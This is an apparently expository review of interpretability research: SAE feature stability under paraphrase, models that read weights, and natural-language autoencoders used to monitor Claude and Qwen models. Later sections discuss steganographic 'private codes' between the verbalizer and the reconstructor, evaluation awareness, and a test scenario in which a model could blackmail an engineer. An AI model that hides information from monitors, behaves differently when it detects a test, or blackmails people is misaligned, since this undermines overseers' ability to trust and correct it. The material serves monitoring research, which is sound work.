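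One task was to simulate a block that computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1 h),$$

where GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU and the reader receives the vector $h$ alongside the weights. Accuracy rose to 45% and stayed there. Compared with the 10% expected from guessing, this looks like a reader that has half learned to use the weights. Kabra and colleagues then checked how well a classifier could do with $h$ alone, and it reached 45.1%. The formula explains why. The output contains $h$ itself, so when the added term is small, $h$ is often enough to give the answer. They also measured which input tokens received the strongest training signal. Weights of a normalisation step took a disproportionate share, while the matrices that do most of the computing received comparatively little.

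The similar accuracies, 45% and 45.1%, are strong but indirect evidence, because the answers could differ even when accuracy is the same. A direct check would keep $h$ fixed and replace $W_1$ and $W_2$ with another network's. If the reader doesn't use these matrices, its answers would stay the same.

Kabra and colleagues got past the plateau mainly by changing the reader's task. They split each simulation into five passes, in which the reader only had to multiply one weight matrix by a vector, and ordinary code did everything else, including adding $h$ back in. The shortcut no longer works on this task, because multiplying the same vector by a different matrix gives a different product. They also trained the reader in four stages, from random matrices up to real transformers. Together, the reader and the outside code reached 99.0% accuracy on held-out transformers.

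Learning to use the weights for one task did not help the reader with every other task. When Kabra and colleagues later trained a reader to detect backdoors, it reached an AUC of 0.73 when trained from the successful simulator, compared with 0.81 from scratch. The simulator had learned to multiply matrices, but most of the diagnostic questions were about properties such as the overall size of the weights.

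## Sparse autoencoder features under rewording

People label an SAE feature by looking at text that activates it, which doesn't show how often the feature stays inactive on other text that fits the label equally well. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might stay inactive on half of them. SAE researchers measure this with *feature sensitivity*, the chance that an active feature stays active when the text is reworded but keeps its meaning. The name is confusing here because earlier sections called this property invariance. A feature with perfect feature sensitivity may have no sensitivity in the earlier sense, since it may also stay active when the meaning changes.

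Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define the score of feature $i$ as

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x') = 1\big],$$

where $A_i(x) = 1$ means that the feature is active on text $x$, and $\text{Para}(x)$ is a distribution over paraphrases of $x$. If a feature is active on four texts, each with two paraphrases, and stays active on six of the eight paraphrases, its score is 0.75. The formula starts only from texts on which the feature is active, so it never penalises a feature for being active too often.

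### Testing features on newly written text

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test whether a feature activates on new texts similar to those that already activate it. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short snippets on which the feature was active and ask for new texts that keep what the snippets have in common and vary in the same ways. The score is the share of ten new texts that activate the feature. The test doesn't rely on a label for the feature, because when a text written from a label fails to activate the feature, the cause could be either the feature or the label. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description of the feature to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

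To check the generated texts, people compared individual texts with a feature's snippets without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the snippets, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts. The 83% figure is imprecise (95% interval about 64% to 93%), but only one of the 62 generated texts seemed unrelated. Most of these failures were therefore not due to bad test texts.

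The main test used an SAE with a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a feature sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. With ten texts per feature, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so the count of 82 is uncertain. Chance explains few of the 23 lowest scores. Three of the eight features that scored zero may have done so because the new texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, which left no preceding context.

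Average feature sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Seven types of smaller SAEs showed the same decline. One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" stays inactive because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active instead. The SAE's activations as a whole still contain the information, but someone who monitors only the general feature misses it.

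These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues dropped any feature that had fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens (words or pieces of words) or that stayed inactive on more than a tenth of its own shortened snippets. The filters removed 51% of features from the narrowest of these SAEs and 79% from the widest. The decline persisted with other cut-offs for the snippet filter, but the results provide little evidence about the rarest features or those that need a long context.

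### Rare features and the size of the active set

Huang and colleagues grouped the features of TopK SAEs by how often they are active. A TopK encoder gives every feature a score, keeps the $k$ highest scores, and sets the rest to zero. A ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero. Suppose $k = 3$ and the highest scores are 5.0, 3.2, 1.1 and 1.0. If a rewording lowers the third score to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged, the fourth feature replaces the third, whose activation drops from 1.1 to zero although its score fell by only 0.2.

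They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tested them on paraphrases that GPT-4o wrote and people checked. To separate the effects of $k$ and dictionary width, they trained three SAEs for each combination of three values of $k$ and three widths. The table gives the average feature sensitivity of rare features, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of a separate sample of activations. These features are still fairly frequent compared with some in the work of Tian and colleagues, whose filter kept features active only 15 times in two million tokens, or 0.00075%.

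| Setting varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features, $k$ = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Rare features became 14.8 points less stable as $k$ increased, while width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range of $k$, with the error at the largest width falling from 1.35 to 0.89. Choosing $k$ by reconstruction error alone would therefore select the SAE with the least stable rare features.

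Part of the decline may come from how the groups are defined. At the largest width, the average feature is active on at most 0.26% of activations when $k = 32$ and at most 1.04% when $k = 128$. Raising $k$ therefore brings many features into the "rare" group that were previously too infrequent to qualify, so the three averages cover different features. The group also leaves out most of the dictionary. In the largest SAE, about 8,760 of the 11,890 features that were ever active (74%) fell below the 0.5% minimum.

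Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with higher feature sensitivity in SAEs that had more active features. This may be because they mostly studied other types of SAE, but their choice of examples may also explain the difference. Ten of the 15 snippets they used for each feature came from its strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues also counted weak activations. Suppose a feature scores 5 and the cutoff for selection is 3. Lowering the cutoff to 1 increases the feature's margin from 2 to 4, so it is more likely to stay active after rewording. The lower cutoff also admits a feature that scores 1.1, which a small change can remove. Tian and colleagues' test mainly measures the gain for strong activations, while Huang and colleagues' test also counts the new, fragile ones.

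### Why features near the cutoff drop out

Huang and colleagues use each feature's *margin* $m$, its distance above the cutoff, to explain why some features drop out under paraphrase. If a paraphrase changes that distance by $\eta$, the feature drops out when $\eta < -m$. If $\eta$ is typically about the same size for all features, those with small margins should drop out more often.

One study sorted selected features into eight groups by their margin above the cutoff. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out under a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the farthest. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 pairs of texts, which suggests that they include selected features with negative scores. The ReLU would have set those features to zero anyway, so the 94.1% figure probably overstates the loss of active features.

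Negative scores also complicate the claim that features drop out because competitors displace them. Huang and colleagues note that at high $k$ the lowest selected score is often negative. Every feature with a positive score is then selected, so an active feature can drop out only if its own score falls to zero or below. Closeness to the threshold also predicted dropout in a public SAE for Gemma-2-9B, where each feature has its own fixed threshold and features do not compete for a place. The dropout rate there fell from 61.8% nearest the threshold to 1.5% farthest from it.

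*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found similar instability after changes inside the target model. In 74% to 89% of cases, zeroing one feature in an earlier layer changed which features a later TopK SAE selected. Features entering or leaving the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in the code. In a comparable pair of ReLU SAEs, features crossing zero accounted for only 5%, because a ReLU feature shrinks gradually to zero while a TopK feature can drop to zero from a sizeable value.

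### A repair and its side effect

Huang and colleagues then added a penalty to SAE training. It applies when a feature is active on a text but its score on a paraphrase is not at least a small margin above a weighted average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. On 1,712 pairs not used to choose the method, the feature sensitivity of rare features rose by 8.83 points, from 0.467 to 0.555. Reconstruction error barely changed (0.880 to 0.888).

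Simpler penalties did worse than the new one on the development pairs. Rewarding overall agreement between the two sets of active features gained 7.1 points, compared with 12.3 for the new penalty. Widening the gap at the cutoff for every text lowered feature sensitivity by 15.6 points and quadrupled the reconstruction error. The new penalty had little effect on other target models, gaining 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and losing 0.8 on Gemma-2-9B.

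This penalty does not discourage a feature from being active on unrelated text. A supplementary control tested for that by pairing each text with a paraphrase of a different text. The first two rows below come from that control, and the other three are calculated from its averages.

| Rare features | Original training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Still active on the true paraphrase, $S$ | 0.690 | 0.755 |
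| Active on a paraphrase of another text, $b$ | 0.452 | 0.507 |
| $S - b$ | 0.238 | 0.248 |
| $S / b$ | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| $(S - b)/(1 - b)$ | 0.43 | 0.50 |

(The originally trained SAE scores 0.585 in the main comparison on the development pairs and 0.690 here, so the figures are comparable only within one comparison.)

The penalty raised $S$ by 6.5 points and $b$ by 5.5, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the two is essentially unchanged. The last row looks better because it is an estimate of the reliable share, under the assumption that a feature either responds reliably to the meaning or is active at random at rate $b$. When a feature is used to detect a meaning, false alarms matter as much as misses. The joint score from the section on sensitivity tests, $\tfrac12(1 + s - h)$, counts both. Here $s = 1 - b$ and $h = 1 - S$, so the score rises from 0.619 to 0.624. The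 repaired features stay active after rewording more often, but they are hardly any better at distinguishing a text from an unrelated one.

### Correcting for how often a feature is active

If a feature is active at random on a share $p$ of inputs, regardless of content, it is also active on a share $p$ of paraphrases, so $S = p$. A feature that is always active, like the constant encoder, scores 1. Huang and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it affects how to read their comparison between rare and common features. They define common features as those active on at least half of the sampled activations. If $S$ were measured on the same kind of input, a common feature that was active at random would score at least 0.5, and a rare one at most 0.05. The high scores of common features, 0.956 to 0.998 in the two main settings, would then be weak evidence of stability.

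However, Huang and colleagues estimated frequency on a million activations, apparently one per token, while they measured $S$ on the average of all the activations in a text of up to 64 tokens. Before selection, an SAE's scores are a linear function of the activation plus an offset, so a feature's score on the average activation is its average score over the tokens. In a 50-token text, a feature that scores 10 on one token and $-1$ on the other 49 averages $-0.78$, so it is inactive on the average activation. Another feature might score 0.3 on every token, too low to be selected on any single token, but be selected on the average activation because averaging lowers the other features' peak scores.

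The limits of 0.5 and 0.05 therefore can't be subtracted from the published scores. The control with mismatched paraphrases measures the base rate on the right inputs, and for rare features that rate is 0.452, about nine times the supposed upper limit of 0.05. The problem is much smaller for the million-feature SAE that Tian and colleagues tested. About 107 of its features are active on each token, so the average feature is active on roughly one token in 10,000 and would rarely be active on a short text by chance.

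Researchers had a remedy for image networks long before SAEs. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, counted a unit as firing when its output passed a threshold, and set each threshold so that the unit fired on 1% of random inputs. They then took the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, transformed them slightly, for example by moving the picture, and computed

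$$\text{invariance score} = \frac{\text{firing rate on transformed inputs}}{\text{firing rate on random inputs}}.$$

A unit that fires at random or always fires scores 1. With a base rate of 1%, the highest possible score is 100. The best single-layer network averaged 32.41, so its units fired on about a third of the transformed inputs. Networks in which every unit had learned nearly the same function tended to score very low.

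SAE features have very different base rates, which makes their ratios hard to compare. The ratio's maximum is $1/p$, where $p$ is the feature's base rate, so it is 2 for a feature active on half of all inputs and 100 for one active on 1%. Ranking features by the ratio would therefore favour rare ones. A tester can avoid this by raising the thresholds until all features are equally frequent, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, or by reporting both rates for each feature.

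### Changes of script, language and context

The overlap between whole sets of features also has a base rate. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) measures the Jaccard overlap between the features active at the end of two sentences, which is the number active in both divided by the number active in either. In Gemma models, the overlap averaged about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. If both sentences have the same number of active features, an overlap of $J$ means that each shares a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of its active features with the other, which is about 70% for paraphrases and 44% for unrelated sentences.

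Karne used Serbian because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Switching scripts is therefore a rare example of a text change that preserves meaning almost by definition. The same sentence in the two scripts had an overlap of 0.58, slightly higher than the overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase, even though the target model receives entirely different tokens.

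A larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), found feature overlaps of 0.73 for a change of script, 0.63 for an English paraphrase and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian. The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase was still 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. These figures use the activation at the last token. Averaging over tokens, as Huang and colleagues did, gave the same ordering but separated related pairs from unrelated ones less clearly.

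Individual features did worse than these averages suggest. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. These features missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase. That factor is probably too high, because the English paraphrase resembles the sentences used for selection. The features also missed content in Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as in Latin-script Serbian, a comparison that doesn't have this problem.

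Paraphrase tests also leave out changes to the surrounding text. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) found that, across 27 public SAEs, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper to a request changed features more than small edits to its words or punctuation did. They compared features at the same position in the request each time. Some of this change may be correct, because an activation also carries information about the text before it. For someone who wants to know only what the user asked for, it is still a failure of invariance.

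### Features that encode wording

Some features should switch off when the wording changes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared features that recur when researchers retrain an SAE from a new random start with features that don't. Labels for the non-recurring features often described letter patterns, capitals, prefixes or punctuation. A feature for capital letters should switch off when a paraphrase has none, but $S$ counts this as a failure. Huang and colleagues mention this limitation.

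The method of Tian and colleagues handles features for specific words better than paraphrasing does. If all the snippets contain the word "former", the new texts should contain it too, so a feature for that word can score 1. A paraphrase may replace the word, giving the same feature a score of 0. A low score from paraphrases alone therefore can't distinguish a feature that encodes wording from an unreliable one.

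To tell them apart, the tester can vary wording and meaning separately. One of the texts that Huang and colleagues used begins "Former secretary of state Hillary Clinton meets voters", and its paraphrase has "ex-secretary" instead. Two further texts could keep the word "former". One changes only "meets" to "greets", and the other is about something else, such as "Of the two plans, the former costs less". The expected results are:

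| Type of feature | Word and meaning kept | Meaning kept, word replaced | Word kept, meaning changed | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes the meaning | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| Encodes the word | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| Encodes the meaning unreliably | sometimes active | sometimes active | inactive | inactive |
| Always active | active | active | active | active |

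The first column distinguishes features that encode the word from unreliable ones. A tester can often fill it in by sorting existing paraphrases by whether they keep the word.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) similarly tests both whether features stay active when reasoning is reworded and whether they activate without reasoning. Token-injection experiments first pick out features that respond to particular words. For each remaining feature, a language model proposes what the feature responds to and then looks for counterexamples. It paraphrases reasoning texts that activated the feature to find versions that don't, and writes texts that contain no reasoning but might still activate it.

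Fewer studies hold the wording fixed and change the meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tests whether an SAE represents different senses of the same word with different features. SAEs designed for a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity did not necessarily separate the senses better. A word's sense changes only when the surrounding text does, so a feature could pass the test by responding to neighbouring words. Sentence pairs that differ in a single word, such as "approved" and "rejected", would reduce this problem if the tester compares the features at a later word that both sentences share.

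## Encoders that describe activations in words

For a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), both tests compare the claims in its descriptions rather than their wording. But most published evaluations of NLAs start from the reconstruction score and test whether a description that scores well is also true.

### What the reconstruction score measures

Write $z$ for the verbalizer's description of an activation $h$, and $R(z)$ for the reconstructor's estimate of $h$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and train both parts to minimise the squared error

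$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2 .$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $\bar h$ is the mean activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}.$$

Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. If the verbalizer wrote the same text for every activation, the reconstructor's best output would be the mean activation, and the FVE would be 0. The score therefore detects complete collapse. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

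A high FVE is weaker evidence that the details of a description are right. Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$), which the topic and last few words of a text may well supply. Slava Chalnev, who developed the same method independently, found that the right activation could be picked out from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that linear probes still classified the same activations better than Chalnev's decoder did, and Chalnev took the retrieval result mainly as a sign that the training loop worked. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

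A verbalizer can also score well by quoting the source text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor that received only the last twelve tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on the language model Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at twelve positions. A verbalizer could therefore reach an FVE of 0.6 by doing little more than repeating the end of the input.

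### Anthropic's checks on its own NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic ran five evaluations in settings where they knew what an activation should contain. For example, a conversation might imply a trait of the user, such as occupation. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five evaluations. The scores are therefore useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that the activation is needed to get the answers.

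They also looked for *steganography*, meaning information that the verbalizer passes to the reconstructor other than through the plain meaning of the words. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, then measured the FVE again. It fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow over training. Removing contradictory claims or compressing the description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those edits also remove information.

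These tests check the invariance of the reconstructor, which takes the description as input. To test the verbalizer's invariance, a tester would reword the text that the target model reads and compare the claims in the two descriptions. Because the verbalizer samples its words at random, the tester would also need several descriptions of each activation, as with the language models that read weights.

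### From rabbit to mouse

To test whether descriptions have anything to do with what the target model does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one and measured the effect on the model's output. At the end of the line about grabbing a carrot, they changed every element of the description connected with the rabbit rhyme: "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. With $\Delta$ as the edited reconstruction minus the original one, they changed the target model's activation at that position to

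$$h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a different layer.

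A vector built from a text full of mice might promote the word "mouse" in any context. A second edit avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the prompt. This raised the share of odd answers more than a random vector did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers or any particular answer. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface.

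### Test transcripts and real use

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a sensitivity test to *evaluation awareness*, meaning whether a model represents that it is being tested, which nobody can observe directly. They changed the situation in ways that should raise or lower this awareness, then checked whether the descriptions changed too. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model flagged any of the descriptions.

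Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming problems), and below 1% on real conversations. Opus 4.6 never stated a suspicion in the destructive-coding test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 50 internal coding sessions as a further control. The grader flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

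Test transcripts differ from real use in wording and format, so a verbalizer could recognise a benchmark question even if the target model does not represent that it is being tested. The researchers designed the grader to ignore descriptions that mention only format or subject, and its grades matched their judgments on 97% of 186 descriptions. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise.

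Steering provides more direct evidence. Adding a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting the vector lowered it on all six. The verbalizer therefore responds to that direction in activation space, but the unsteered activations that the grader flagged may not all contain it.

The percentages depend heavily on how many tokens are sampled. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of triggering the grader, 26% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens, but only 6% with ten. Sampling can also miss awareness. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing conditions,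 not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

### Themes and false details

Some claims in the descriptions are false. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check each against the source text. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of those naming a person, place or other entity and 24% of those giving a detail such as a quotation. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a real Korean chronicle that wasn't in the passage.

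Two signs suggested that a claim in a description was true, but neither was decisive. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. True claims also recurred more often in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Recurrence isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer is describing very similar activations and can repeat the same mistake.

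All of this concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The error rate could be higher or lower for claims such as "the model is planning to mislead the grader", which can't be checked against the text.

### Flipping one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measures how far the reconstruction depends on each specific claim. The score, $\tilde r$, is the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched pairs and 1 is perfect. A language model then rewrites the description $z$ so that one claim $c$ becomes false or switches to another value and everything else stays the same. With $z_{\neg c}$ for the edited text, the effect of the flip is

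$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

A claim counts as *grounded* if changing it lowers the score by more than a threshold $\tau$. Suppose a description mentions a concert in Boston and scores 0.84. If changing "Boston" to "Denver" lowers the score to 0.83, the drop of 0.01 is too small for the claim to count as grounded at any threshold Dingeto used.

The test covered 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. Only 4.2% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10, yet the descriptions as a whole scored 0.84.

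These numbers are reliable only if each edit changes the target claim and nothing else. One editing model did this in 68.4% of cases. In the rest, it tended to rewrite the surrounding words too, which inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. Dingeto therefore used another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

To find out what supports the high overall score, Dingeto changed the whole description in several ways:

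| Change to the description | Reconstruction score | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The paraphrase result agrees with Anthropic's. Together with the flip test, it suggests that the reconstructor uses the general meaning of a description and hardly any of its individual facts.

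Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the score can miss information that is in the activation. In one control, Dingeto appended candidate topics to descriptions and ranked them by the score. This recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. This estimate is rough because the two procedures differ, but even at 7.5%, most specific claims would be ungrounded.

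Many of the specific facts also seem to be missing from the activation. After correction for chance, a linear probe recovered specific facts about 6% of the time, compared with about 18% for the general topic. If the verbalizer mentions Boston when the activation contains nothing about it, the error is in the verbalizer. A good reconstructor should ignore the word, so the reconstruction score doesn't penalise the error.

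Flipping a single claim usually changes the reconstruction very little, yet editing a description in the mouse experiment changed the model's behaviour. Two differences in method help to explain why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced every mention of the rabbit and its rhymes, whereas a flip changes one claim and leaves the rest of the description supporting the original reading. They also divided $\Delta$ by its length before adding it to the activation, so even a very small difference between the two reconstructions could change the activation substantially. The mouse experiment therefore shows that the direction of the difference is meaningful, while the flip test measures its size.

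### False words that only one reconstructor understands

A claim can be checked against the source text, but with ordinary text nobody knows exactly what the activation contains. Dingeto therefore also trained small language models on artificial stories built from a template. Each story has a name, a place and an object before the position where the NLA reads the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. The activation can't contain the activity or the ending, because the model hasn't reached them yet.

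In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA described her as being at a market with a mirror, and added that she goes on to paint and finds a shell. This description scored 0.94. Flipping individual words gave the following results, with grounding at a threshold of 0.05:

| Word in the description | True? | Drop in score when flipped | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | yes | 0.01 | no |
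| market | no | 0.10 | yes |
| mirror | no | 0.11 | yes |
| paint | no | 0.14 | yes |
| shell | no | 0.00 | no |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. Dingeto calls such words a *private code*. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so training rewards any consistent use of words that helps the reconstructor. If the verbalizer regularly writes "market" when the story is set in a forest, the reconstructor can learn to produce a forest activation from that word. "Paint" can also carry information, even though it refers to a part of the story that the model hasn't read yet.

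Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. To test whether the codes were specific to a verbalizer and the reconstructor it trained with, Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. The share of coded words that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. A reconstructor trained on differently phrased descriptions gave nearly the same results.

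A paraphrase test could easily miss this kind of code. Rewriting "Mia at the market" as "Mia, who was at the market", or translating it into French, leaves the false place intact. Anthropic's paraphrase checks are good evidence against codes hidden in word choice or order, but not against a consistent substitution of one meaning for another. Only the artificial stories show that such substitutions occur. Dingeto attributes the released Qwen NLA's ungrounded claims mainly to details missing from the activation.

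### Training a model towards its own reconstruction

If descriptions leave out part of an activation, one could train the target model to make its activations easier to describe. Dingeto tested this by adding a training term that pulls each activation towards the NLA's reconstruction of it. At every strength tested, this removed facts about the story that a probe could previously read, although the model's *perplexity*, the standard measure of how well it predicts the next word, didn't change. Newly trained probes couldn't read them either, so the facts had disappeared rather than moved to another part of the activation.

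For example, suppose the activation is $(a, b)$ and the description conveys $a$ but not $b$, so the reconstruction is $(a, 0)$. The squared error is $b^2$, which the target model can reduce to zero by setting $b$ to zero. The reconstruction is then perfect because the model has deleted what the description left out. If later predictions don't need $b$, perplexity stays the same. This is the partial collapse seen in self-supervised learning, but it affects the target model as well as the encoder.

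Dingeto's alternative adds small linear classifiers to the target model's training. They predict chosen facts from the text using the model's activations, and their errors count towards the loss. In the artificial stories, new NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. On a small real model, Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that occurred in the preceding text rose from 6% to 44%. The benefit covers only facts chosen in advance, and most of it disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers.

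### Starting from false descriptions

NLA training begins with a *warm start*, in which a Claude model reads pieces of text and writes what a language model might be representing at the end of each. The verbalizer and reconstructor first learn to imitate these guesses, then train on reconstruction. If reconstruction rewarded accurate descriptions, this later training should correct a warm start built on inaccurate guesses.

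Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by asking Claude to write false statements related to each text. After the warm start, the NLA trained on these statements had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for a control trained on ordinary descriptions. By the end of training, the two were nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.70. But Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts and judged 99.3% of the claims from the NLA started on false statements implausible, meaning untrue of the text.

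The control wasn't accurate either. Reconstruction training made it less truthful, lowering the share of its claims that were plausible from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. With the false start, the final share was 0.7%, but the FVE was only 0.02 lower than the control's. An auditor who compared the two NLAs by FVE would consider them about equally good.

This is partly because Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to make everything else up. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers those words, reached an FVE of 0.67. This is consistent with Bazzani and Mossing's finding that twelve tokens of source text are enough for an FVE of 0.64 on another Qwen model. The false statements may also help, because they still vary with the topic in a way the reconstructor can learn.

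Reconstruction training removes text that carries no information about the activation. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, and it disappeared from the NLA's output within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the input can help the reconstructor, so training may not remove it.

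These results come from one small model and 20,000 documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate about themes despite a lower reported FVE of 0.61. The judges and instructions differed, so the accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't support treating a higher FVE as a sign of more accurate descriptions.

### Does the description come from the activation?

A researcher may learn nothing new about the target model even from a true description. The verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it could recover the prompt from the activation and then work out a plausible answer, as it would if given the prompt directly.

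*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model's prompt without extra training, while LIT fine-tunes the model to answer questions about activations. On six sets of factual questions, such as the currency of a country, LIT averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B and Patchscopes averaged 38%. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 64% from the text and the question, without activations. Ministral 8B scored 68% from the text alone, higher than either method. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a method reads the target model's knowledge.

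To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned target models on invented people. When each person's attributes matched common associations with the name, LIT named the country of origin correctly 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the attributes were shuffled. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, the verbalizer did better on the original attributes than on those the target model had learned, so it was evidently answering from its own associations. When both the names and the attributes were made up, neither method got any answers right.

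Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, where the verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the target model had not. Both methods still gave some correct answers, which could not have come from the target model's knowledge. This result is weaker because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would get at least a tenth right.

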